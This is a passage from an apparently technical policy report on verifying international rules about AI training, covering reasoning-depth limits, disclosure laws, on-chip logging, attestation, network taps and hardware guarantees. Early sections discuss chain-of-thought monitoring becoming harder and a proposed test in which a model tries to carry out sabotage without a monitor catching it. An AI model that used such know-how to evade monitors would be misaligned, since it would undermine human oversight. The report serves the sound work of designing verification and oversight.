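with both logarithms rounded up, where width is how many numbers each vector contains. A network with 64 layers and a width of 5,120, reading 65,536 tokens, has a depth of 64 × (52 + 16 + 17) = 5,440. Writing a long chain of thought doesn't increase this, because every token is a readable stop along the way. Running all the layers twice per token doubles it to 10,880. A thousand COCONUT-style steps would bring it to 5.4 million.

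No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so a treaty could set the limit at 20,000. That would allow all of these models but limit our example network to three steps of reasoning in vectors. An inspector could calculate the depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use before training starts, which is a great advantage over any rule that depends on how the finished model behaves.

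The limit would still be somewhat arbitrary. Pachocki offered a factor of two as reassurance, but Redwood Research considers even a doubling through looping equivalent to years of normal growth in depth, so their disagreement begins at about that level. The formula also gives one existing model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a high depth because of calculations that Redwood Research considers harmless. Its result doesn't change when several deeply looped models switch from exchanging text to exchanging vectors. The formula also leaves out most training choices by design, so Google's accident would not have changed the result.

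### Is it a wise rule?

Some researchers would rather regulate whether a model can be monitored than how it is built. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes that companies use a model internally only if it fails to carry out difficult sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after researchers have done their best to help it succeed. The monitor could read the chain of thought or use any other technique for looking inside the model. Under this rule, companies could adopt neuralese if they also found a way to read it.

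One participant in the same discussion replies with two reasons to prefer a rule on architecture. By the time anyone can run the sabotage test, the company has spent a great deal of money on the model and will dispute every detail of the method. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. The original proposer answers that it's easier to get a technique withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm. Another participant thinks neuralese is too vague a concept for binding rules. Yet another thinks a ban on architectures with unlimited hidden depth is feasible, because these have a precise mathematical definition.

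The case for an architectural rule is stronger for rival states than for companies. Two governments that don't trust each other could agree on a formula for depth fairly easily, but they would struggle to agree on how hard to push a model in a sabotage test or what counts as catching it.

But the rule might protect a safeguard that won't last, chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki expects such monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *What is neuralese?* reports that some at OpenAI defend Astra by saying that monitoring was never a perfect or long-term solution, and replies that this is no reason to give up one of the few working safeguards before a replacement exists. That seems right, but a treaty takes years to negotiate, and the safeguard may be much weaker by then. Redwood Research already describes Astra's reasoning as substantially harder to monitor than that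 of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being an important part of it.

If neuralese makes models much more capable, states will give up more by obeying a ban and be more tempted to break it. *What is neuralese?* notes that nobody has really demonstrated such benefits yet, which may be an argument for agreeing on a rule early.

### What developers already have to declare

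Some governments already require companies to describe their data and designs. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers its architecture, its number of parameters, and where its training data came from and how the provider selected it. The AI Office can ask for this documentation. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template that requires the main public datasets and, for large companies, the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content.

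A separate, voluntary EU code of practice also covers the reasoning problem. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the code, the kind of report called for in the position paper becomes a filing with the AI Office.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic data, but it need not describe the model's architecture.

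These duties produce declarations that the authorities have few ways to test. The AI Office has no established method for proving that the documented dataset is the one the developer used, and the AI Act's preamble discourages the office from checking training data work by work for copyright. AB 2013 sets up no inspections. Both laws also exempt the systems a rival state would worry about most, which are those made only for military or national security purposes. In California, the exemption applies only if federal bodies are the only ones that can use the system.

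Public descriptions can also be so general that they are almost impossible to disprove. Google's 2025 model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, describes the pre-training data as a large and diverse collection that includes public web documents, code, images, audio and video. That description would fit whether or not the collection included ten thousand papers on dangerous viruses. To check the rules in this section, states would need declarations that identify the actual files.

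### Why 90% is much easier than 100%

Even with the actual files, a verifier would be able to check rules about most of the data much more reliably than rules about all of it. If 10% of the documents in a training set break a rule, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

Now suppose the violation is only 305 million tokens of biothreat text, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used, hidden among Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens. If the documents are of similar length, about one in 18,000 breaks the rule, and the verifier has to test some 54,000 to have the same chance of finding one. A computer could test that many, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would raise about 54 false alarms for every three real violations. Readers of Cankaya's draft raise a similar objection to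 software that judges whether a workload broke a rule, saying that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them.

A careful cheater would leave the biothreat collection out of the declared files. Olmo 3's 1,024 chips could have trained on it in about three minutes, and their run lasted eight days longer than its reported speed would suggest. A rule that covers 90% of the data would leave 550 billion of Olmo 3's tokens unchecked, about 1,800 times as much text as the biothreat collection.

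A 90% check would work better for some of the candidate rules than for others. It could establish which main sources a model learned from, or whether another company's outputs made up a large part of its training data. It would also work fairly well for architecture, since every token passes through the same network. However, a developer might convert a finished model to a looped design with some further training. For required safety data, the developer only has to prove that the model was trained on one particular dataset and that nothing afterwards undid its effect. The check would work worst for a ban on pathogen sequences, because a tiny amount of forbidden data may be enough to matter. To verify such a ban, states would need a much more complete record of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error,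 if engineers can make them secure enough for a rival to trust.

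## What can AI chips themselves report?

AI chips carry out every calculation in a training run, so a record made on the chip could be far more detailed than anything an outsider could measure. But the chip belongs to the prover, who can open it, reprogram it or replace it. A useful design must record the right facts about a job and give a rival good reason to believe the record.

### Fingerprints of the weights

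In Shavit's 2023 design, chips log occasional traces of training, the prover keeps records that explain the traces, and governments track chips from the factory so that inspectors know which ones exist.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so training software splits the weights into pieces called shards and puts one on each chip, where it changes with every update. In the first stage, the chip's firmware (its lowest-level software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments and sends a copy of the shard to storage that the prover controls. It also hashes the shard and writes the hash to memory that only the firmware can change. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

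In the second stage, after an inspector reads the hash, the prover has to produce the matching shard and explain where it came from. For each logged hash, the prover supplies the transcript of the run (its data, hyperparameters and checkpoints), at first only in hashed form. The two sides then open the transcript on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both have secured, and test whether the run it describes produces the logged shard. If it does, the verifier can run programs there to check whether the data and hyperparameters follow the rules.

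A shard is good evidence because it is specific. Even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, a shard would have far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, and a given history of data, settings and random numbers leads almost exactly to one of them. Shavit thinks it plausible that a cheater couldn't find a second convincing history for the same shard, but nobody has proved this.

The firmware can make a false history harder to invent by logging a hash of the planned data and hyperparameters before training starts. The prover can't yet know what the later snapshots will contain, so it can't tailor the plan to fit them. This doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. A prover might also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run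 to start from random weights produced by a known procedure. Ordinary post-training always starts from an existing model, so the prover would presumably have to present pretraining and post-training as one run, which would be awkward.

The third stage is a directory of who owns which chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the size that efficient training requires. A consortium of governments could count chips at these factories, track them through packaging and register the final owner. If any went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible.

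### How many chips must inspectors check?

Ideally, chips would report their logs remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's protections. Shavit therefore adds inspections, because most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. An inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for tampering, either in the data centre or at a neutral site to which the prover has sent the chip.

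The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose the prover owns *C* chips, each capable of *a* operations a day, and secretly spends *H* operations on a forbidden run over *T* days. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability *H*/(*aTC*). If each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it saved at least one during a monitoring period of *T*ₘ days is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying the two gives *q*, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence:

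*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ))

To catch the run with probability *P*, inspectors must check at least *s* chips in each period, where

*s* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *q*) × *T*ₘ/*T*.

In one of Shavit's examples, the prover has 100,000 H100 chips and the forbidden run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over a year, the run would occupy 314 of the chips. Each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days, so 95% of the chips in the run will have saved one within 30 days. The chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is therefore about 0.003. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need to check about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year. Less frequent logging slows training less but requires more inspections. At one snapshot every 50 days, the same formula gives about 1,600 a year.

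Large runs are much easier to catch than small ones, because they occupy more chips:

| Size of the forbidden run (FLOP) | Chips needed for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

The guarantee is a little weaker than it looks, because a snapshot from the first *H* operations does not prove a violation. The prover could have stopped there and stayed within the limit. The formula therefore applies only to runs of at least 2*H* operations, and a verifier should set *H* to half the limit it wants to enforce. Using fewer chips for longer helps a cheater very little, because inspectors then have more chances to sample each chip.

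Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The assumed stock of chips was more than five times the world total in 2022, but it no longer looks large, given that OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A larger stock requires more inspections to catch a run of a given size, though frontier runs have been growing too.

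A weakness of the scheme for enforcing rules on data is that it can miss a short extra training run. A snapshot reflects everything the model has learned so far, so if the main run included forbidden text, the prover's transcript should either reveal the text or fail to lead to the right weights. But Olmo 3's 1,024 chips could train on O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat text in only about three minutes. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, there is roughly an 80% chance that no chip would save a snapshot in that time.

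The firmware also has to identify which part of memory to copy, because different programs store weights in different places. Some work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling, has no weights to log. Until there is a reliable way to distinguish this work from AI work, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor.

### Secure boot and attestation

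All of this assumes that the chip is running the agreed firmware, which secure boot is meant to ensure. When the chip starts, a small built-in program checks the firmware's digital signature, and the chip runs only if an approved party signed the firmware. The firmware can then control what the chip does until the chip is turned off. NVIDIA has already used signed firmware this way to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its consumer chips.

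For international use, Baker and colleagues want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it without leaving signs. They also want each chip to hold a private key that its owner can't read or overwrite, so that the system software can sign messages. The chip's maker normally decides which software to approve, but it might be possible to give the verifier that power. Owners can often turn secure boot off, so either a firmware update would have to remove that option or a counter in the chip would have to record any time spent running other software.

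The verifier can check the result remotely through a process called attestation. The chip or its host processor signs a report containing a hash of the software it loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hash matches that of software the verifier trusts, and that the report includes a random number the verifier has just sent, which prevents the owner from replaying an old report. Because the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the whole process depends on the manufacturer's honesty.

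### Workload certificates

Shavit's chips save occasional traces and leave the explanation to the prover. Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious scheme in which the chips produce a signed account of each job, called a workload certificate. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The prover loads a job and labels it. The labels state whether the job trains a model or uses one, and which parts of memory or which data packets will hold the weights, the training data and any data from users. The code needs no label, because the prover has to load it anyway.
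2. The system software, which secure boot has fixed in place, checks the labels against the code and against what happens during the run. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so a block of memory labelled "weights" that takes no part in this is suspicious.
3. The system software tests whether the model, data and code obey the rules, or records what a later test will need.
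4. The chip signs the result. It can also keep a secure count of its certificates, so that the prover can't quietly delete one.

The second step is the hardest. The software can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the model. A prover could disguise a forbidden model as ordinary output, or generate forbidden training data inside the cluster so that it never arrives from outside. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research problem. A prover might also mix altered chips in with unaltered ones. To prevent this, each chip could be designed to work only with chips that present a certificate showing that they run the agreed software.

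A certificate about **data** would show that the files with certain hashes were used to train a particular model, which a commitment alone can't show. But it wouldn't show what the files contain. To show that no document contains a listed pathogen sequence, a program has to search the files, and the certificate must cover the result of the search. A certificate for one training run also doesn't show that there were no other runs.

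A certificate about **architecture** would show that code with a certain hash built and trained the network. Since the code specifies the layers and how they connect, a program could use it to calculate a property such as Redwood Research's measure of hidden reasoning depth, and certify only that the result was below 20,000. This would give a rival much better evidence than a company's word. But the code that runs a finished model can differ from the code that trained it, for example by sending each token through the same layers more often. The verifier would therefore need a second certificate showing which model and code produced the outputs.

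Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version from 2023. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an approach by the company EQTY. Keys inside the processor and the AI chip sign both a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. If an automated check replaces the auditor, the temporary key can sign a statement that reveals only that the model passed. The paper presents this as an option for countries while engineers develop more trusted hardware.

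### Reports from thousands of chips at once

O'Gara and colleagues discuss "verifiable training reports", which rely on the same mechanisms. They suggest that, for rules on content, developers could use protected areas of the chip to prove that they used or avoided a particular dataset, or ran a safety test.

They also point out that no chip handles the whole job, so each chip's certificate can cover only part of it. Large training runs usually split the layers among groups of chips, so those with the middle layers receive only intermediate numbers, not text. Developers also train several copies of the network in parallel on different batches, so the chips that do receive text each get only a fraction of it. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to verify a dataset reliably under these conditions. Architecture is also hard to verify, because one chip may hold only two or three layers out of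 a hundred. Someone would have to assemble thousands of signed fragments and check that none was missing, and a prover could make this harder by spreading the run over several data centres.

### Confidential Computing

A chip could also run the verifier's tests on the prover's secrets. It would do this with Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features, including secure boot, that keeps data encrypted or sealed off even from the computer's owner. Each side encrypts its data and gives access only to one agreed program on specified hardware, and both can study the program beforehand. The chip runs the program and signs the result to confirm that the program produced it.

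This could help with a ban on pathogen sequences, where the verifier may not want to reveal its full list and the prover doesn't want to reveal its data. The program could check the data against the list and report only "pass" or "fail". A one-bit answer also protects the prover against a test secretly designed to extract a model's weights, since it can't carry much information.

Baker and colleagues report that NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built versions of Confidential Computing for AI chips or announced plans to. Intel, AMD and Arm offer versions for ordinary processors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used some of this technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot is evidence that a developer and a government can work this way when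 both want to. But neither was trying to cheat, and testing a model is easier than proving which data went into it.

Until recently, the technology was also too limited for training large models. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that versions for AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips. Two months later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported measurements from a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips that also encrypted the links between chips. Training was 10–13% slower than without protection, entirely because of the encrypted communication between chips. Answering users' questions was about 1–3% slower when the software was well configured.

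These results come from a company in the field, Confidential.ai, and measure only speed. The company assumed that the security works and did not measure traffic between servers, though a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers of this size. A slowdown of 10% or more is also a serious drawback for a frontier developer. Shavit expects provers to accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

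Encryption can also interfere with other checks. NVIDIA's version of Confidential Computing switches off tools that engineers use to see what a chip is doing, since they might leak protected data, and a network tap can't read encrypted traffic without the key. Baker and colleagues suggest, as one option, using Confidential Computing for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware and leaving it off during normal operation.

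### How secure are these features?

The security record of such features is mixed at best. According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Confidential Computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. A high count partly reflects a healthy search for flaws, and some products, including the iPhone, have become much harder to break. Still, a government with physical access to the chips and a strong motive would be a far more dangerous attacker than these researchers.

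Commercial pressure is part of the reason. Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed. Experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Many of these experts also recommended a separate area of the chip that handles only security, because a simple component is easier to secure. NVIDIA's AI chips instead rely on a processor that also performs other functions.

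Developers have their own reason to want better protection, since the same features help prevent theft of their models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires AI chips to check their own start-up software with a mechanism built into the hardware, and to store the results so that others can verify them remotely. This should make the basic components more common. But security standards are meant to protect the chip's owner, whereas in arms control the owner is the suspect, so a feature that works well for security can still fail for arms control.

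Ansari says that using these features to certify AI workloads still needs research and development, but argues that the features don't have to be unbreakable. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough if tampering leaves evidence. This fits Shavit's covert adversary, which fears exposure. Chips then can't replace inspectors, because somebody has to look for the evidence.

### The cost of replacing chips

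Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the hardware itself usually stay for the life of the chip. If a serious one came to light, states might have to replace the chips before they could trust them again. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. At $30,000 each, replacing that many would cost

4 million × $30,000 = $120 billion.

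The figure covers the chips alone, and sales have grown rapidly since.

States could instead wait for new chips to outnumber the old ones. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year and every new chip has the required features, today's chips would make up about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. But the old chips could still train any model they can train today, so inspectors would have to monitor them by other means.

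*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) suggests a way to include older AI chips that lack security features. A protected area of an ordinary processor keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy arithmetic to the AI chip, and repeats a random sample of the calculations to catch false results. The design aims to certify that training used differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person's data. The same idea might work for other rules about how a model was trained, but it shifts the trust from the AI chip to the ordinary processor, which is also a complex chip that some company designed.

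### What if a rival designed the chip?

If the United States wanted to verify a training run on Huawei chips in China, a chip designed by a company under China's control would sign every certificate. China would have the same problem with American models trained on NVIDIA chips. A dishonest designer could keep copies of the secret keys, approve firmware that leaves things out of the log, understate the chip's speed or add hidden circuits that switch off the reporting.

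Baker and colleagues propose solutions to several of these problems. The parties could cancel the designer's keys and issue new ones. They could start a compliant chip together, perhaps in simulation, and record the correct hash of its software, so that the verifier needn't rely on the hash the designer provides. They could also compare the chip's speed with that of known chips. Hidden circuits are harder to rule out, because the verifier must check both that the physical chip matches the published design and that the design itself contains no backdoors.

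Engineers can check whether a chip matches its published design by taking it apart, as the semiconductor industry already does to investigate faults and patent disputes. Technicians remove the layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope and work out the circuit from the images. The process destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. To save time, a laboratory could work on different layers of many identical chips at once, or scan only the part responsible for security. Researchers do not yet know how to match the images to the published design as reliably as states would need.

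Checking the design for traps is easier if the security component is simple and public. OpenTitan, a Google project, and Caliptra, from the Open Compute Project, are open designs for the component that secure boot relies on. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra. The verifier would still have to confirm that the open component controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. AI may reduce the labour involved. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help engineers decide what to protect, plan tests and build formal proofs. Its case study covers one module of an open-source NVIDIA design, a much easier task than checking a complete data-centre chip made by a rival.

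Because scanning destroys chips, inspectors can do it only to a sample. Aarne and Petrie give the relevant formula. If a batch contains *n* compromised devices and inspectors test a random fraction *p* of all devices, the chance that they test at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1,000 devices are compromised and one in every 1,000 devices is tested, the chance of catching at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 3,000 compromised devices, the chance would be about 95%, and with ten it would be about 1%. These figures assume that the test always detects a compromised device. If it did so only half the time, the 63% would fall to 39%.

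Sampling therefore works much better against a large forbidden training run, which needs thousands of compromised chips, than against small violations. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model from a protected system might require only one compromised device. As a second safeguard, they suggest distributing chips to buyers at random. If 1,000 compromised chips were scattered among 4 million, a cheater who bought 100,000 chips would receive only about 25 compromised ones.

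Rivals could also design security components together. Aarne and Petrie discuss this for guarantee processors, separate security chips that would sit beside each AI chip, but the same reasoning applies to any security component. Engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice to each other, which would make it difficult to slip in a deliberate weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency, for example, of weakening two American encryption standards.

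If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own version of the component to the same specification. Every message would pass through both versions, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would have to trust the other's chip, and a third country could trust the pair as long as it didn't expect the two rivals to collude. In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplication raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip, which seems bearable. Both sides would still have to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs. The proposed solution is to put one casing inside another, with each side making one. Physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography, and nobody can yet prove that a casing is secure, as they sometimes can for software.

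These measures would mostly apply to chips that nobody has made yet. Baker and colleagues think on-chip verification could become practical in the longer term, after states have started with other methods. A security component inside an AI chip always competes with the chip's main job for space, speed and time to market. This is their main argument for moving verification into separate devices, which the two sides could design for security alone and attach to chips already in use.

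## What can devices attached to the chips report?

The verifier can build separate devices in its own factories instead of relying on a supply chain that the prover may control. Baker and colleagues still expect these devices to be hard to secure, but easier than the AI chip itself. However, a device outside the chip has to infer what the chip is doing from the data, power or heat going in and out, so these devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

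Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust for nuclear inspections and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Other researchers have shown that a saboteur can plant a backdoor by changing only the impurities in a chip's silicon. This adds no circuits, so inspectors would probably miss it even with an electron microscope.

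The main candidates for separate devices are network taps, which record data moving between machines; guarantee processors, which share a sealed case with an AI chip; and analog sensors, such as power meters.

### Where a network tap can sit

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. On an optical fibre, this can be as simple as fusing a second strand of glass to the first, so that 5 or 10% of the light goes to the monitor. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares taps in different parts of a data centre:

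- At the **edge**, where cables leave the building, a tap can capture training scripts, users' prompts and the model's answers.
- On the **storage network**, it can capture the datasets that the chips read and the checkpoints that they load or save.
- On the **compute network**, which connects the AI chips to one another, it can capture intermediate results. These include activations, the values that one layer passes to the next, and gradients, from which the optimiser works out how to adjust the weights.

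The storage network is the natural place to check a rule on data. The training code, which usually enters at the edge, is the most direct evidence of architecture and training method. Gradients can then help confirm that the chips ran that code. They are very specific evidence because each gradient depends on the weights, the batch of data and the training objective.

The amount of traffic differs enormously between these places. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 H100 chips answering users' questions would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. A common format wraps each token in so much labelling that it takes up about 250 bytes, so the traffic at the edge would be

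385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second.

The links between the same unit and the rest of a training cluster could carry 25.6 terabytes a second, or about 270,000 times as much.

Baker and colleagues also consider tapping individual chips, where data moves at terabytes a second. But the memory is in the same package as the chip, and NVIDIA's links between chips are proprietary, so tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers or racks are easier to build and have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second. Even at that speed, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 10 seconds, or 8,640 drives a day.

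A tap must therefore either keep a random sample of the data or reduce it to hashes. Hashing works if the prover stores the original data, which is realistic at the edge and for training datasets. But nobody could store all the gradients, and recomputing them exactly enough to match a hash is hard. For the compute network, Cankaya suggests keeping small samples of the actual numbers instead. An optical switch would connect a recorder to one of 256 fibres at a time, in random order. Sampling 0.01% of the traffic this way might cost $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million.

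Taps can also miss data or record data that nobody can read. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its chips in one "pod", so a whole frontier training run could happen without any data crossing a tap between pods. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with copper cables, which are harder to tap than optical fiber. Cankaya expects tapping copper to require help from hardware makers and at least a year of preparation. Data from a tap is also unreadable if Confidential Computing encrypts it with keys that even the prover can't access.

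### From traffic to code

Even a complete recording would be hard to interpret. AI chips run kernels, small low-level programs for operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The verifier wants to know whether the kernels and numbers in the recording came only from the declared training code. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

They suggest two approaches. The verifier could start from the declared code, work out which kernels and data it should produce, and compare these with the recording. This may require both sides to trust the same compiler, the program that translates code into kernels. Or the verifier could start from the recorded kernels and try to reconstruct the code. In either case, the verifier should first rerun some kernels on secure chips to confirm that the instructions do what the chip's designer says they do.

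For example, a limit on hidden reasoning depth would be difficult to verify with these devices. Suppose a prover declares a network with 64 layers but secretly runs every token through them twice. The verifier would see the kernels it expected, but twice as many, and the prover could claim that it had processed more text. To disprove this, the verifier would have to follow individual tokens through the network.

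The prover can make verification much easier by labelling its traffic. In Cankaya's proposal for the compute network, each transfer would carry a short header naming the job, the layer, the training step and the type of data. The labels might be false, but they are specific enough for the verifier to test a sample of them by rerunning the work.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would do the checking. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. If somebody tried to break into the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys on both chips. That circuit could also blow thousands of microscopic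 fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

The proposal is known as flexHEG, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". It is flexible because the guarantee processor runs ordinary software, which the parties can update when they agree on new rules. They could require an update every three months and have the guarantee processor block any chip that missed one. Whoever approves the updates would have a lot of power, so one suggestion in the proposal is for a group of states to share control.

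Each chip handles only a fragment of a training run, which is a problem for workload certificates. FlexHEG might solve it by having guarantee processors exchange signed messages and combine their reports into one claim, such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP", without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues also expect flexHEG to verify architectures and training techniques, and perhaps to block large training runs of especially risky kinds of model. To check compliance with a rule on data, each guarantee processor could in principle hash the batches that reached its chip, and the processors could together confirm that every batch came from the declared dataset.

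Using attached devices to check data or architecture is much less developed than using them to check compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion report, gives a detailed example of counting FLOP across many chips. A check on data or architecture would also have to distinguish weights from training data, as workload certificates would have to.

Of the designs the companion report compares, putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip or its circuit board would give the best access and make it hardest to bypass. But adding it to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. The transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chip makers start.

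A retrofitted version could be ready sooner. The most promising option is to put a guarantee processor in a replacement network card, the part through which a server's chips communicate with other servers. Other companies might be able to build this without the AI chip's maker, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip. Another option is to plug a device into a spare slot and read the AI chip's memory directly, although a sophisticated owner might be able to fake what it reads. Any retrofitted device is easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

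How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a state has promised. To verify past training, an enclosure that shows traces of tampering may be enough. A promise about future training requires one that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because a state that openly abandons an agreement no longer cares about leaving traces.

The companion report suggests that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. Its goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 was very ambitious. The prototype it mentions only measures power use from outside the chip. Both states would still have to trust the guarantee processor or build duplicate versions of it, which is the sort of problem Cankaya wants to avoid.

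### Power meters and other analog sensors

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, while measuring each chip separately might require changes to the servers.

These sensors may reveal a model's rough size as well as the type of work. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used records of power, temperature, clock speed, memory and utilisation to judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large that model was. Size is one property of an architecture, so this goes slightly beyond a compute check. However, some of these readings come from inside the machine, where the prover could falsify them.

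Even accurate power readings are hard to interpret. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have optimised it. The energy needed for each operation also varies with the number format, memory traffic and cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The same power reading might therefore come from one amount of training or a different amount of question answering.

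Like a chip's own counters, power meters reveal almost nothing about the subject of the data. The numbers a chip multiplies slightly affect its power use, but a meter that takes a thousand two-byte readings a second produces only two kilobytes a second. A tap between servers has to handle about 50 million times as much data.

A change in architecture might alter how power use varies over time, so the verifier could notice that a job doesn't match its description. The verifier would need to know the expected pattern, either from running the declared job on similar chips or from a detailed model of that job. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might be able to fit a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern. Their scheme uses power readings mainly to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

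The table shows what each device could contribute if the verifier can interpret its record:

| Device | Training data | Architecture | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap at the edge | Datasets arriving from outside | Code, if it enters this way | Training scripts |
| Tap on the storage network | Files that the chips read | Size of the saved checkpoints | Order of the data |
| Tap on the compute network | Indirect evidence from gradients | Size and order of the activations | Gradients and how often chips exchange them |
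| Guarantee processor | Potentially every batch | Potentially the kernels of every layer | Potentially every update |
| Power meter | Almost nothing | Perhaps the model's rough size | Whether the chips are training |

### One training step in the MIRI design

Cankaya's MIRI working paper combines taps with later checks on a sample of the work. Its example follows a user's question through the system. Training is harder to cover because so many chips exchange data. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or add taps that sample the storage and compute networks.

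One update of Olmo 3's weights took about five seconds on 1,024 chips. To see how the design might handle such an update, suppose the whole cluster is sealed except for tapped cables, and the training data comes from storage outside it.

1. A batch of about 8 million tokens, or 32 megabytes, travels from storage to the chips. The verifier's tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
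2. The chips calculate gradients and exchange them. At two bytes per weight, one full set is 64 gigabytes, or 2,000 times the size of the batch. This traffic stays inside the sealed cluster, so no tap has to record it.
3. The tap sends its hashes to the verifier through a fibre, and a splitter gives the prover an identical copy. The tap sends no timestamps, because somebody could hide a message in their last digits. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives.
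4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If they match, the tap has sent only what it should.
5. The prover stores the plain record and describes it in a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains. One entry might say that the hashes from a certain five seconds are batch number 412,000.
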